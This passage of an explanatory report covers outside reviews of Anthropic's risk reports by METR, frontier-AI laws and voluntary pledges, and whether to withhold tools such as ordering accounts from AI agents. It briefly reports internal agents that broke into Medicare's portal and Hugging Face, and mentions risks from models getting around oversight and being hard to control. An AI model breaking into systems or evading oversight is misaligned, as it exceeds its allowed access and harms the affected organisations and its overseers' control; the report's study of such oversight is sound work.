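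METR was more critical of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its May review, METR (2026) objected to a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. With a more capable model, the same weak argument could have led Anthropic to a wrong conclusion.

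By November METR had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Such a disagreement matters even when the risk is low, because a warning threshold is useful only if the company recognises when its models have crossed it.

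Outsiders checked the misalignment section less thoroughly. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions. A reviewer who sees only the developer's argument can find gaps in the reasoning but cannot discover results that the developer left out.

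Anthropic has since given METR more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who have company computers and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

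Readers may still be unable to check the evaluators' work. When METR did a separate study of how fast Anthropic is developing AI, Anthropic removed a lot of information that it considered commercially sensitive or useful to anyone trying to develop AI faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish admitting that this makes METR's conclusions harder to verify.

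Even a thorough review of a model would not cover the enzyme laboratory's permissions, monitor or supplier. The laboratory has to test those itself or pay someone else to do it.

### Legal duties and voluntary pledges

The main laws on frontier models put duties on developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The code asks them for two parts of a safety case: a written justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, and a description of foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

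California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework each year that explains how they identify, reduce and govern catastrophic risks, according to Aesop Academy (2026). They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but the law does not require outside evaluation. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315.

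Companies can promise more in their own policies than in the documents they write for regulators. TensorFeed notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which contains its High and Critical thresholds, goes beyond the company's legal obligations. OpenAI's framework for the Californian and European rules applies its risk procedures to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from getting around oversight. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists a similar criticism by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. The gap matters because the agents that broke into Medicare's portal and Hugging Face were internal.

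In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, six technology companies went further than SB 53 by pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company could also end its arrangement with embedded evaluators when their findings became inconvenient, although it would have to explain this publicly.

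Voluntary guidance from three US government agencies most closely addresses the laboratory's question. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance advises organisations to give agents only the tools they need and to test the controls before use. It also advises staff to confirm after an incident that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work before they restart an agent. The laboratory could apply the same rule to restoring its agent's ordering account.

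### Should some tools be withheld whatever the evidence?

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI did not say what those improvements would be. A safety case would have to specify them so that people outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had met its own condition.

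On 30 November, OpenAI also proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The limits would apply to models rather than tools and could change as safeguards improve.

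Others want to keep certain decisions from AI permanently. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its objection is partly moral, so a lower error rate would not answer it.

Another reason to withhold a tool is that developers may not be able to test the agent enough. If a single failure could kill millions of people, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per task might be too high. Showing that the rate was no higher would take about three billion realistic trials without a failure, which is more than any developer can run.

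A permanent ban could cost lives if an agent one day proved much more reliable than a trained crew at telling an airliner from a fighter. People make fatal mistakes too, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. A ban can also hurt defenders. A hospital under cyber attack may need an agent that can disconnect infected computers within seconds, before any person could approve it. The hospital could reconnect a computer that the agent disconnected by mistake, so it can accept weaker evidence for that tool than for one that deletes files.

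Withholding part of a tool is often enough. The laboratory could let the enzyme agent fill in orders but have a biologist send them from an account the agent cannot access. This would take her only about five hours a month. When the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible and a delay would do little harm, the laboratory has little reason to let the agent send orders, however well it did in the trials.
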